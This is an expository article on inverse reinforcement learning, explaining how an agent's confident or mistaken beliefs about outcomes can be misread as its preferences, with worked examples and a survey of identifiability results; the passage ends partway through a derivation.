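# Inferring reward functions from agents that hold confident beliefs about outcomes

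## How a choice depends on both wants and expectations

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or from its observed behaviour. A reward function describes what the agent wants in numbers, with higher numbers for what it wants more. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can.

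Other fields study the same problem under other names. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, a practice they call revealed preference. In one branch of econometrics, researchers estimate the preferences behind whole sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work alongside IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled people as guessing each other's goals by running a model of a planner backwards, from actions to goals.

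IRL is most useful where nobody can write the reward down. For example, there is no formula for a good drive home, but drivers' route choices reflect how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

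A driver who takes the long way round may like the scenery, or she may wrongly believe that the motorway is shut. Her route is the same either way, but only a liking for scenery belongs in her reward function.

### Rewards, dynamics and beliefs

The dynamics of the world are the actual probabilities that actions lead to particular outcomes or, when one decision follows another, to next states. An agent's expectations may differ from these probabilities. A conditional belief is the probability an agent assigns to an outcome, supposing that it takes a certain action or learns a certain fact. For example, the dynamics of a lottery might give each ticket a one in ten million chance of winning, while a buyer's conditional belief that she will win if she buys a ticket is one in a thousand.

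Decision theory puts wants and expectations together in the expected utility of an action ("utility" is the economists' word for reward). Take every outcome the action might have, multiply its utility by the probability of getting it, and add up:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here U(o) is the agent's utility for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent itself assigns to o if it takes action a. The agent chooses using only these two quantities. The true dynamics affect the outcome it gets after it acts.

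Most of the IRL literature deals with chains of decisions, which it describes as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it may lead:

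Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and choosing from there on. If the agent makes only one choice, Q is the expected utility of that choice. If it makes a series of choices, expectations enter at every step, so a wrong belief about one transition can distort the value of actions many steps before it.

### The inference problem

The observer has a record of behaviour and a choice model, which is an assumption about how an agent with given wants and expectations picks its actions. The observer looks for a reward function that produces the recorded behaviour under this model. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual version of the problem, in which the observer knows the transition probabilities but not the reward, has a set of expert trajectories, and looks for a reward function under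 which the expert's policy is optimal.

Stated this way, the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this difficulty degeneracy and proposes heuristics for choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

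Strict optimality is also a poor description of people, who don't do the same thing every time. Most current work therefore assumes noisily rational choice. The agent usually takes the action that looks best to it, sometimes takes another, and takes a bad-looking action less often the worse it looks:

P(agent chooses a) = exp(EU(a) / σ) / Σₐ′ exp(EU(a′) / σ)

In words, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. In a chain of decisions Q(s, a) takes the place of EU(a). The number σ is the noise scale. Many papers write β for 1/σ and call it the rationality parameter; as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, moving β from zero to infinity takes the agent from completely random choice to perfect optimisation. The formula is easiest to use as a statement about two actions at a time. Divide the probability of a by the probability of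 b, take the logarithm, and everything else cancels:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = (EU(a) − EU(b)) / σ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b. An action that looks better by one unit of σ is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other. The all-zero reward no longer fits all behavior, because it predicts that the agent is equally likely to pick each option in a single choice, and data can contradict that.

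Several different assumptions lead to the exponential formula. In the econometric version, which Rawat and Rust derive, the agent always takes its best option, and its choices look noisy only because its reward includes passing likes and dislikes that the observer can't see. If these follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices the observer sees follow exactly this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula by assuming only that a person settles for a good-enough expected reward. The more shortfall she tolerates, the lower β is. *LESS is More* (2020) starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

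Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, turns Luce's principle into a requirement on how an agent ought to choose. Suppose the odds of a over b depend only on the difference in their values, d, through some increasing function ψ(d). If there is a third action c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. Pitis notes that with only two actions, any increasing function of the difference would meet the requirement, because there is no third comparison to constrain it. Luce's principle also fails when options are near-duplicates. A second, almost identical route ought to take its share mostly from the route it resembles, but under the formula it takes share from every route in proportion.

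In a choice between two options, the formula never gives the worse-looking one a probability above one half, however large the noise σ is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the common practice, in learning from human comparisons, of treating β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Lowering β moves the predicted choices towards fifty-fifty but never past it. So if an agent keeps picking the option the observer considers worse, noise alone can't explain the pattern, and an observer who won't revise the expectations they attribute to the agent has to revise the wants instead.

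### Whose probabilities?

The choice formula needs the agent's conditional beliefs, but standard IRL algorithms use the true dynamics instead, usually without comment. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that earlier work fits the reward by assuming the agent plans with the real transition probabilities. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. They add that "model-free" IRL still relies on it, even though the algorithm learns from recorded transitions rather than explicit transition probabilities. A recorded transition shows what happened next, which may differ from what the agent expected.

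There are good reasons to assume that an agent's expectations match the real dynamics. An observer can estimate the dynamics from data but can't look inside the agent's head, and someone who has driven the same streets for twenty years probably has roughly accurate expectations about them. The assumption is much less reliable for people working an unfamiliar machine. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and fitted a model of what the players seemed to think the controls did. This model explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. Twelve players of one game are thin evidence about people in general, but they do show that the probabilities a person acts on can differ in practice from the real ones.

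*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats the agent's reward function, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. Standard IRL treats the belief and the real dynamics as the same thing.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent can open one of two doors, A or B. One hides coffee and the other hides tea, and the agent drinks what it finds. The agent gives probability q to the coffee being behind A. Let D be its utility for coffee minus its utility for tea, so D is positive if the agent prefers coffee and negative if it prefers tea.

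Opening a door does not move the drinks. The agent's conditional belief that it gets coffee if it opens A is therefore q, and its conditional belief that it gets coffee if it opens B is 1 − q. Writing U(c) and U(t) for the utilities of coffee and tea:

EU(A) = q · U(c) + (1 − q) · U(t)

EU(B) = (1 − q) · U(c) + q · U(t)

Subtract the expected utility of B from that of A. The coffee terms leave (2q − 1) · U(c), the tea terms leave −(2q − 1) · U(t), and together they make (2q − 1)D. Now set the noise scale σ to 1, which amounts to measuring utility in units of noise. The log-odds formula gives

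log [P(A) / P(B)] = (2q − 1)D

For a coffee drinker with D = 2, the agent's choices vary with its belief like this:

| q (belief that coffee is behind A) | Log-odds of A | Chance of opening A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% |

The agent's taste for coffee is the same in every row, and only its belief changes, yet it goes from nearly always opening A to nearly always opening B. Its choices depend on the product of (2q − 1) and D, so different pairs of belief and desire can fit the same record of choices.

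Since there are only two actions, the exponential form used here doesn't follow from Luce's principle and has to be assumed. The percentages depend on this assumption, but under any rule that favours the door with the higher expected utility, the agent opens A more often than B exactly when (2q − 1)D is positive.

### Three ways to be certain

An agent is certain of an outcome when it gives the outcome probability 1, or a probability so close to 1 that the observed choices don't reveal the difference. For example, with D = 2, an agent with q = 0.99 opens A 87.7 per cent of the time, and an agent with q = 1 opens it 88.1 per cent of the time. Even an observer who already knew D would need about 23,000 choices before that gap reached two standard errors.

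Certainty says nothing about accuracy, and the observer's trouble depends on what the agent is certain of.

Suppose the agent is certain that the coffee is behind A (q = 1), and it is. The log-odds are then D. An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate gets the sign of D right, but learns its size only through the assumed noise, because the agent never has to weigh a chance of coffee against a sure cup of tea.

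Suppose the coffee drinker is certain that the coffee is behind A (q = 1), but it is actually behind B. The coffee drinker opens A 88 per cent of the time and gets tea. An observer who assumes it knows where the drinks are will infer that D is −2 and conclude that it prefers tea.

An agent may also be certain that an outcome will happen whatever it does. Suppose it believes the host will bring it coffee whichever door it opens. One number q can't express this, since the chances of coffee behind A and behind B must add up to 1. Let x be the probability the agent assigns to getting coffee if it opens A, and y the probability if it opens B. The calculation above now gives log-odds of (x − y)D, and (2q − 1)D is the special case where y = 1 − x. With x = y = 1, the log-odds are zero for every value of D, so the agent opens the doors equally often, and an observer who assumes the agent knows the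 real dynamics concludes that it doesn't care what it drinks. Similarly, a student who is sure she will pass whether or not she revises doesn't revise, however much she wants to pass.

### Models that keep beliefs separate

The basic remedy is to model the agent's expectations separately from both the reward function and the true dynamics. "Conditional belief model" is an umbrella term for the families of models that do this, which were developed in different fields for different purposes.

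Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wanted to explain how people jointly attribute beliefs and desires to someone else. In the Lunar Lander work, which comes from robotics, the belief is about what the controls do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer people's preferences from choices that may reflect false beliefs, poor planning or inconsistency over time. Econometricians sometimes take the reward as known and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that took it as known that a server wants to win the game, and estimated what the players believed about where to serve. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025), the agent is a person judging an AI system, and the beliefs to model are about what that system is doing.

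Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) offer a general framework for learning descriptions of sequential decision behaviour, with reward learning as one of many cases. But a result about one family does not necessarily hold for another. A belief about where the coffee is and a belief about what a joystick does are both conditional beliefs, but different evidence would reveal them.

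## What can be learned when the agent is certain and right

When an agent knows exactly what the outcome of each of its actions will be, it has no false beliefs for an observer to mistake for desires. The observer still can't recover the whole reward function, because a choice between two sure outcomes shows which one the agent prefers but not by how much.

### Ranking and strength of preference

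Suppose two agents rank three outcomes (worst, middle and best) in the same order. One has utilities (0, 0.1, 1), so it barely prefers the middle outcome to the worst. The other has utilities (0, 0.9, 1), so it finds the middle outcome nearly as good as the best. We assume for now that neither agent makes mistakes when choosing. Both agents then always make the same choice between any two of these outcomes when each is offered with certainty.

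Suppose each agent can choose either the middle outcome for sure or a coin toss between the best and the worst. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, so the agent that values the middle outcome at 0.1 takes the toss, and the agent that values it at 0.9 doesn't. This one choice distinguishes the two agents, which no number of choices between certain outcomes could do.

Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how gambles can turn an ordinal scale into a cardinal one, a method developed by Frank Ramsey in 1926 and by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose someone would most like to holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between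 Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If she has none when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each answer about a well-chosen lottery halves the range where Bangkok can lie, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. Only the scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature.

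Whether a ranking alone is enough depends on how the observer will use it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, and ask whether every function in the group gives the same answer in the intended application. A ranking is enough if a machine will only ever choose between sure outcomes on the agent's behalf, but not if it also has to choose between gambles. A machine that assigns the first agent rewards of (0, 0.9, 1) instead of (0, 0.1, 1) will turn down the coin toss on its behalf, which lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.4.

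Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result about language models, which developers often train on people's judgements that one response is better than another. No algorithm that sees only such judgements can always pick out the best model. In their example, model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and model B makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons but is much the worse model. Everyone in the example is sure which response is better. But one model has to serve all the prompts, so choosing a model is similar to choosing a lottery over prompts, and rankings within each prompt don't show how much one prompt matters compared with another.

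### Inverse decision theory

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how much an observer can learn from decisions under uncertainty, and how fast. They use inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers had proposed for studying doctors' treatment decisions. In this setting, an agent makes a series of separate yes-or-no decisions, each with a correct answer that the agent may not know for certain.

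Laidlaw and Russell's running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She sees the patient's records and test results, x, which give a probability q(x) that the patient is having one. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know this probability. Her conditional beliefs are therefore accurate and known to the observer, who only has to infer her preferences.

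The doctor can treat or not treat, and the patient can be ill or well, so there are four results and four costs. Her decisions depend on only one number. Let N be the extra cost of treating a healthy patient rather than leaving him alone, and M the extra cost of missing an illness rather than treating it. Any cost she would bear whatever she did makes no difference, so N and M are all that matter. Doubling both changes no decision either, which leaves only their relative size:

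c = N / (N + M)

On this scale a needless treatment costs c and a missed illness costs 1 − c. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c, because it is a mistake only if the patient is well. Not treating has an expected cost of q · (1 − c). The doctor treats when

(1 − q) · c ≤ q · (1 − c)

Expanding both sides and cancelling the common term qc gives c ≤ q. So the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of illness is at least c, and an observer can learn c by finding the probability at which the doctor switches to treating. The doctor would accept M/N = (1 − c)/c needless treatments to avoid one missed illness.

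If she declines to treat a patient at probability 0.30 and treats another at 0.35, then c is above 0.30 and at most 0.35. If c were 0.30, a missed illness would be as bad as 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, needless treatments. If c were 0.35, it would be as bad as 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Her two decisions therefore narrow the ratio to between about 1.9 and 2.3.

Suppose a doctor with the same preferences sees only clear cases. She treats every patient whose probability of illness is above 0.98 and none of the others, whose probabilities are all below 0.02. The observer can infer only that her treatment threshold c is between 0.02 and 0.98, so a missed illness might be as bad as 49 needless treatments or only 1/49 as bad as one. Observing more patients like these would not narrow the range.

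This is why the number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. Say the observer wants to find c to within ε, and will accept a probability δ of failing. It is enough to see one patient whose probability of illness is less than ε above c, and one whose probability is less than ε below it. The doctor treats one and not the other, which traps c between them. Let p_c be the density of cases around the threshold, so that each new patient has a chance of at least p_c · ε of landing in the strip just above c, and the same chance for the strip just below. The probability that m patients all miss a given strip is at most (1 − p_c · ε)^m, which is less than exp(−m · p_c · ε). To keep this below δ/2 for each strip, the observer needs

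m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

For ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 148 decisions if cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (p_c = 1). If the density near the threshold is only 0.05, so that one patient in 400 is within ε of it, this rises to about 2,950 decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor. If there are no uncertain cases, no amount of data helps. Doctors with c = 0.26 and c = 0.74 then treat the same patients, so any method will be off by 0.24 or more at least half the time for at least one of them.

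We can state the same result in IRL terms, with the doctor's belief as the state. Each decision at belief q gives the observer an inequality: c ≤ q if she treats, and c ≥ q if she doesn't. If q is always 0 or 1, the inequalities imply only that c lies between 0 and 1, which the observer already knew.

### Deciders who ignore evidence

Doctors in a hurry don't use everything in a patient's file. Laidlaw and Russell account for this by assuming that the agent picks the best rule from a limited set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

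Suppose a doctor looks only at the pulse. Of the patients with a fast pulse, 40 per cent are having a heart attack, and of those with a slow pulse, 15 per cent. She treats the fast and sends the slow home. An observer who calculates the probability of a heart attack from the whole file, including the ECG, sees her treat a patient at 0.10 (fast pulse, normal ECG) and send another home at 0.60 (slow pulse, abnormal ECG). No threshold fits both decisions. If the observer uses the probability given the pulse alone, her decisions are consistent, and her threshold c is between 0.15 and 0.40.

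Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can still recover c exactly in the limit, at the same rate as before, if the observer knows which set of rules the agent chooses from. The proof requires that raising c only ever turn decisions to treat into decisions not to treat, which is true of rules based on a subset of the evidence. The formula must then use the probabilities given what the agent attends to, which in this example are the doctor's own conditional beliefs, rather than the best available estimate from the full file, even though that estimate is more accurate.

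Inference is harder if the observer doesn't know which evidence the agent ignores. The number of decisions the theorem requires then grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules the observer has to consider, but only with the logarithm of the number of features if the agent relies on a few of them. The theorem also requires an additional smoothness condition, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is not very intuitive. They give a case where c can't be recovered without it.

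The observer can't infer the agent's reward function by assuming only that she is close to optimal. If very few patients have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, a doctor with c = 0.6 loses almost nothing by switching at 0.4, so the observer can't tell her from a doctor whose c is 0.4. The observer needs to know what kind of mistake she makes, and a bound on the lost reward doesn't provide that information.

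The method can be used to compare the thresholds a decision-maker applies to different groups. An observer could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance, and a difference would suggest that the doctor weighs the two errors differently depending on insurance. This interpretation requires accurate probabilities for both groups. All these results also assume that the agent minimises expected cost, and they concern one-off decisions. Laidlaw and Russell think the lesson extends to sequences of decisions but don't prove it.

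### Learning from slips

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses the option it prefers. A noisily rational agent sometimes chooses a worse one, and does so more often when the options are closer in value. An observer can therefore use how often the agent chooses each option to learn how strongly it prefers one to the other, without seeing it choose between gambles.

Suppose the two agents from earlier have a noise scale σ of 0.2, and each chooses between the middle outcome and the worst, both for sure. For the agent with utilities (0, 0.1, 1), the log-odds of taking the middle outcome are 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so it does so 62 per cent of the time. For the agent with (0, 0.9, 1), they are 4.5, and it does so 99 per cent of the time. With enough repetitions, an observer could tell the two apart. A similar result holds for sequences of decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification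 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for an observer who knows the dynamics and the noise scale, noisily rational behaviour is compatible with fewer reward functions than optimal behaviour is.

This is an exception to the claim that choices between sure outcomes reveal only a ranking, but all the information about strength of preference comes from the noise model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists the classical models of choice probabilities, including Louis Thurstone's from 1927 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model is the exponential formula for two options, while Thurstone's usually assumes normally distributed noise. Suppose an agent chooses the middle outcome over the worst about 62 per cent of the time, and the best over the middle about 99 per cent of the time. The gap between best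 and middle is then 9 times the gap between middle and worst under Bradley–Terry, but about 7.3 times under Thurstone. The models also differ slightly on how often the agent chooses the best over the worst (99.3 against 99.5 per cent), so data could in principle distinguish them, but this would take around 6,000 choices between those two outcomes.

A larger worry is that the error rate may not measure importance at all. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. In both pairs, people would pick the better response nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two differences equal importance. The error rate here reflects how easy it is to see which response is better, and this tracks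 how much better it is only if larger differences are always easier to see.

To test this, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. This is good evidence that the amounts add information that the comparisons lack. It is weaker evidence that the amounts measure true strength of preference, because the test scored the models against these stated amounts, and nobody paid anything. In practice, most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so a pair's error rate can't be observed, and any estimate of strength has to use data from other pairs.

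Slips are also least useful when agents are most competent. As σ shrinks, both of the agents above choose the middle outcome over the worst practically every time, so these choices no longer distinguish them. Laidlaw and Russell make a related point about the emergency room, where nobody expects a doctor to randomly fail to treat patients who are clearly having heart attacks.

### Outcomes the agent expects whatever it does

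Some desires leave no trace in a choice even when the agent is uncertain about other things. Suppose there is an outcome e that the agent expects with the same probability r under every action. Let V(a) be the expected utility of action a if something other than e happens. Then

EU(a) = r · U(e) + (1 − r) · V(a)

EU(b) = r · U(e) + (1 − r) · V(b)

EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − r) · (V(a) − V(b))

The agent's utility for e has cancelled, and the choice formula uses only differences in expected utility, so the agent chooses between these actions in the same way whether it wants e or dreads it. The extreme case is the student who is sure she will pass whether or not she revises, for whom r = 1.

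The factor 1 − r also weakens the other evidence that choices give about preferences. For example, an agent might prefer one drink to another by 2 units of noise, but think there is a 90 per cent chance that it will get water whatever it orders. Its log-odds of choosing its favourite then fall from 2 to 0.2, so it picks that drink 55 per cent of the time instead of 88. An observer who knows about the 90 per cent can correct for this, but needs about 42 times as many choices to measure the preference equally well.

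In these formulas, an outcome includes everything the agent cares about in the situation. More often, the agent is certain of one part of the outcome and can influence other parts. Suppose a host will serve coffee whatever the guest does, and the guest picks the cake. If the utilities of coffee and cake add, the coffee cancels as before. If coffee makes some cakes better, the guest's choices show which cake she prefers with coffee, but not how much she likes the coffee.

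In a chain of decisions, a whole family of reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose each state s is given an arbitrary number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent gets this amount whatever it does, so its choices don't change. This technique is called potential shaping. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is one of two changes to a reward function that even noisily rational behaviour can't reveal. The other shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

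The cancellation depends on expected utility, particularly von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of Independence, under which a prize that two lotteries offer with equal probability shouldn't affect the choice between them. People often violate this axiom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The two problems differ only in what both options pay with 66 per cent probability, which is $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second.

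Let v be such a person's utility for $2,400, on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $2,500 has a utility of 1. Taking the sure $2,400 implies that v > 0.33 + 0.66v, so v is above 33/34. Preferring the 33 per cent chance of $2,500 implies that 0.33 > 0.34v, so v is below 33/34. No value of v satisfies both conditions. For people like this, the common outcome affects the choice, and a utility measured by comparing a gamble with a sure thing may not hold for choices between two gambles.

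### Events the agent rules out

Certainty also hides desires that would matter only in circumstances the agent has ruled out. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences, shows why. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and an event is a set of states. He calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts given that event. Intuitively, the agent is certain the event won't happen. Changing an act's outcomes on a null event doesn't affect the agent's preferences, because the utilities of those outcomes are multiplied by a probability of zero.

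For example, a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. A dry walk without it has utility 1, a walk with it has utility 0.8 in any weather, and getting soaked has utility m. If she gives rain a probability ρ, she takes the umbrella when

0.8 > (1 − ρ) · 1 + ρ · m

which rearranges to ρ(1 − m) > 0.2. If ρ = 0, she leaves the umbrella at home for every value of m, so her choice shows nothing about how much she would hate a soaking. If ρ = 0.1, she takes it when m is below −1, and the observer learns which side of −1 she is on. She may be right that it won't rain, and this makes no difference to what the observer can learn.

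The observer can sometimes get around this, because Savage also assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state where it occurs. If the same woman might be soaked by a garden sprinkler, the observer can measure m from her choices about the sprinkler and use the same value for rain. An outcome stays completely hidden only if every event in which it occurs is null. Skalse and colleagues find the same gap in IRL, where the reward for an impossible transition can take any value without changing behaviour. Knowing that the agent gives an event probability zero also doesn't tell the observer what the agent would expect to follow if the event did happen.

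The assumption that desirability doesn't depend on the state is strong, and preferences alone don't establish it. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) discusses the infinitely many other descriptions that fit the same preferences if utility can vary with the state or the act. For example, an agent that gives rain a probability of one half makes the same choices as an agent that gives it a quarter, but whose utilities are twice as large in the rain and two thirds as large in dry weather. The product of probability and utility is the same for both agents in every case.

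Null events can be redescribed in the same way. An agent that assigns rain zero probability makes the same choices as one that thinks rain quite likely but doesn't care what happens to it when it rains. Under Savage's definition, both count as certain of dry weather.

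## How a confident mistake is read as a desire

Romeo kills himself because he is sure that Juliet is dead. But she has only taken a sleeping potion, so his real choice is between dying and living with her. An observer who describes these options correctly and assumes that Romeo knows them has to conclude that he would rather be dead than with her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, uses this example against a view many economists hold, that preferences are just the rankings implicit in people's choices.

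### The dispute over revealed preference

In the book's chapter on the subject, *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), Hausman argues that economists who hold this view misdescribe their own work. He says the preferences they actually use are subjective states, which determine choices only in combination with beliefs. He had made a similar case in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), calling the notion of revealed preference unclear and urging economists to abandon it.

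Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need to know something about an agent's mind to describe its options, but denies that this makes preferences mental states. On her account, the description must fit what the agent believes about its actions and their consequences, and it must include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Because Romeo believes Juliet is dead, his options are "die" and "live without Juliet", and his choice correctly reveals that he prefers the first.

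In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers a different objection, that a pattern in someone's choices can't explain those same choices. She argues that the objection relies on the wrong account of explanation, and that a theory can explain by unifying many facts.

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) thinks the defences fail. He asks why a feature would change the agent's choice, as Thoma's second condition requires. The obvious answer is that the agent cares about it, so an economist who follows Thoma's instructions is using information about the agent's motives without calling it that. On explanation, Beck argues that a preference understood as a mental state narrows down the processes that could have caused a set of choices, while a mere pattern in the choices doesn't.

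A defender could answer that an economist can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what the agent does, without any theory of its motives. But for someone trying to infer a reward function, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Thoma's method gets Romeo right only because the observer already knows that he thinks Juliet is dead, which the observer couldn't learn from his choice alone.

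### Two reasons to call a bet

Romeo killed himself because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead, not because he preferred death to her. In a poker example from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, either a mistaken belief or a desire could plausibly explain the player's behavior.

Alice and Bob are in the last round of a hand. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the one pair of cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised and has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing cards, or she can fold and give up the hand. She may reason that Bob is very unlikely to hold exactly that pair, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want money, which is the obvious goal, or she may want Bob, who she thinks will be more receptive to her later that evening if he wins.

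| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants to please Bob | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, the observer can rule out two of the four combinations of belief and desire. Each belief and each desire still appears in one of the remaining two, so the observer knows which desire goes with each belief but not which pair Alice has.

How often Alice calls may not reveal whether she wants to win or lose either. Suppose the pot holds £300 and calling costs £100. If she wants money and is certain of winning, calling gets her £300 more than folding. If she wants to lose and is certain of losing, calling loses her another £100 to Bob. If she values each pound lost three times as much as a money-lover values each pound won, her reason to call is equally strong in both cases, and the noisily rational choice formula predicts that she will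 call equally often.

Armstrong argues that Alice's play earlier in the evening would not settle the matter, because she could have played hard for money then knowing that Bob would most enjoy a final victory over a worthy opponent. If asked, she also has good reasons to lie about both her poker strategy and Bob. Letting her raise as well as call or fold would give the observer more behaviour to work with, but her choices might then also depend on how she believes Bob would respond to a raise.

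### The curve of solutions

The two doors show the same problem with a continuous range of beliefs. One door hides coffee and the other tea, q is the agent's probability that the coffee is behind A, and D is how much more it likes coffee than tea, in units of noise. Suppose the agent opens A 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds of A are then 2, so

(2q − 1)D = 2, or D = 2 / (2q − 1)

Each belief in the table fits the record equally well with the desire beside it, except for q = 0.5.

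| q (belief that coffee is behind A) | D (coffee minus tea) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | no solution |
| 0.4 | −10 |
| 0.25 | −4 |
| 0 | −2 |

An agent with q = 0.5 would open the doors equally often however much it liked coffee, so the record rules that belief out. The record also rules out weak preferences. Since 2q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, D must be at least 2 or at most −2. The observer therefore learns the minimum strength of the agent's preference, but not which drink it prefers.

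With more observations, an observer could measure the 88 per cent more precisely, but still couldn't tell where on the curve the agent is. An observer who assumes that the agent knows where the drinks are has picked a point in advance. If the coffee is behind B, this observer sets q = 0 and infers D = −2, with a standard error of about 0.1 after 1,000 choices. If the agent is actually a coffee drinker with D = 2 who is certain that the coffee is behind A, the estimate is about 40 standard errors from the truth. The standard error doesn't reflect this mistake because it is calculated on the assumption that the observer is right about the agent's beliefs.

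### Chains of decisions

In a chain of decisions the observer has even more freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward function that fits a given noisily rational policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and assume that every action has some chance. Let p̂(s′ | s, a) be the agent's believed dynamics, and let V be any function at all that assigns a number to each state. Now define the reward as

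r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The reward is the noise scale times the log of the policy, plus the current V, minus the discounted V that the agent expects next. An agent with this reward and these beliefs will follow the policy π.

To check this, suppose first that the agent does value states according to V. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value the agent expects next. That last term cancels the one we subtracted, which leaves

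Q(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s)

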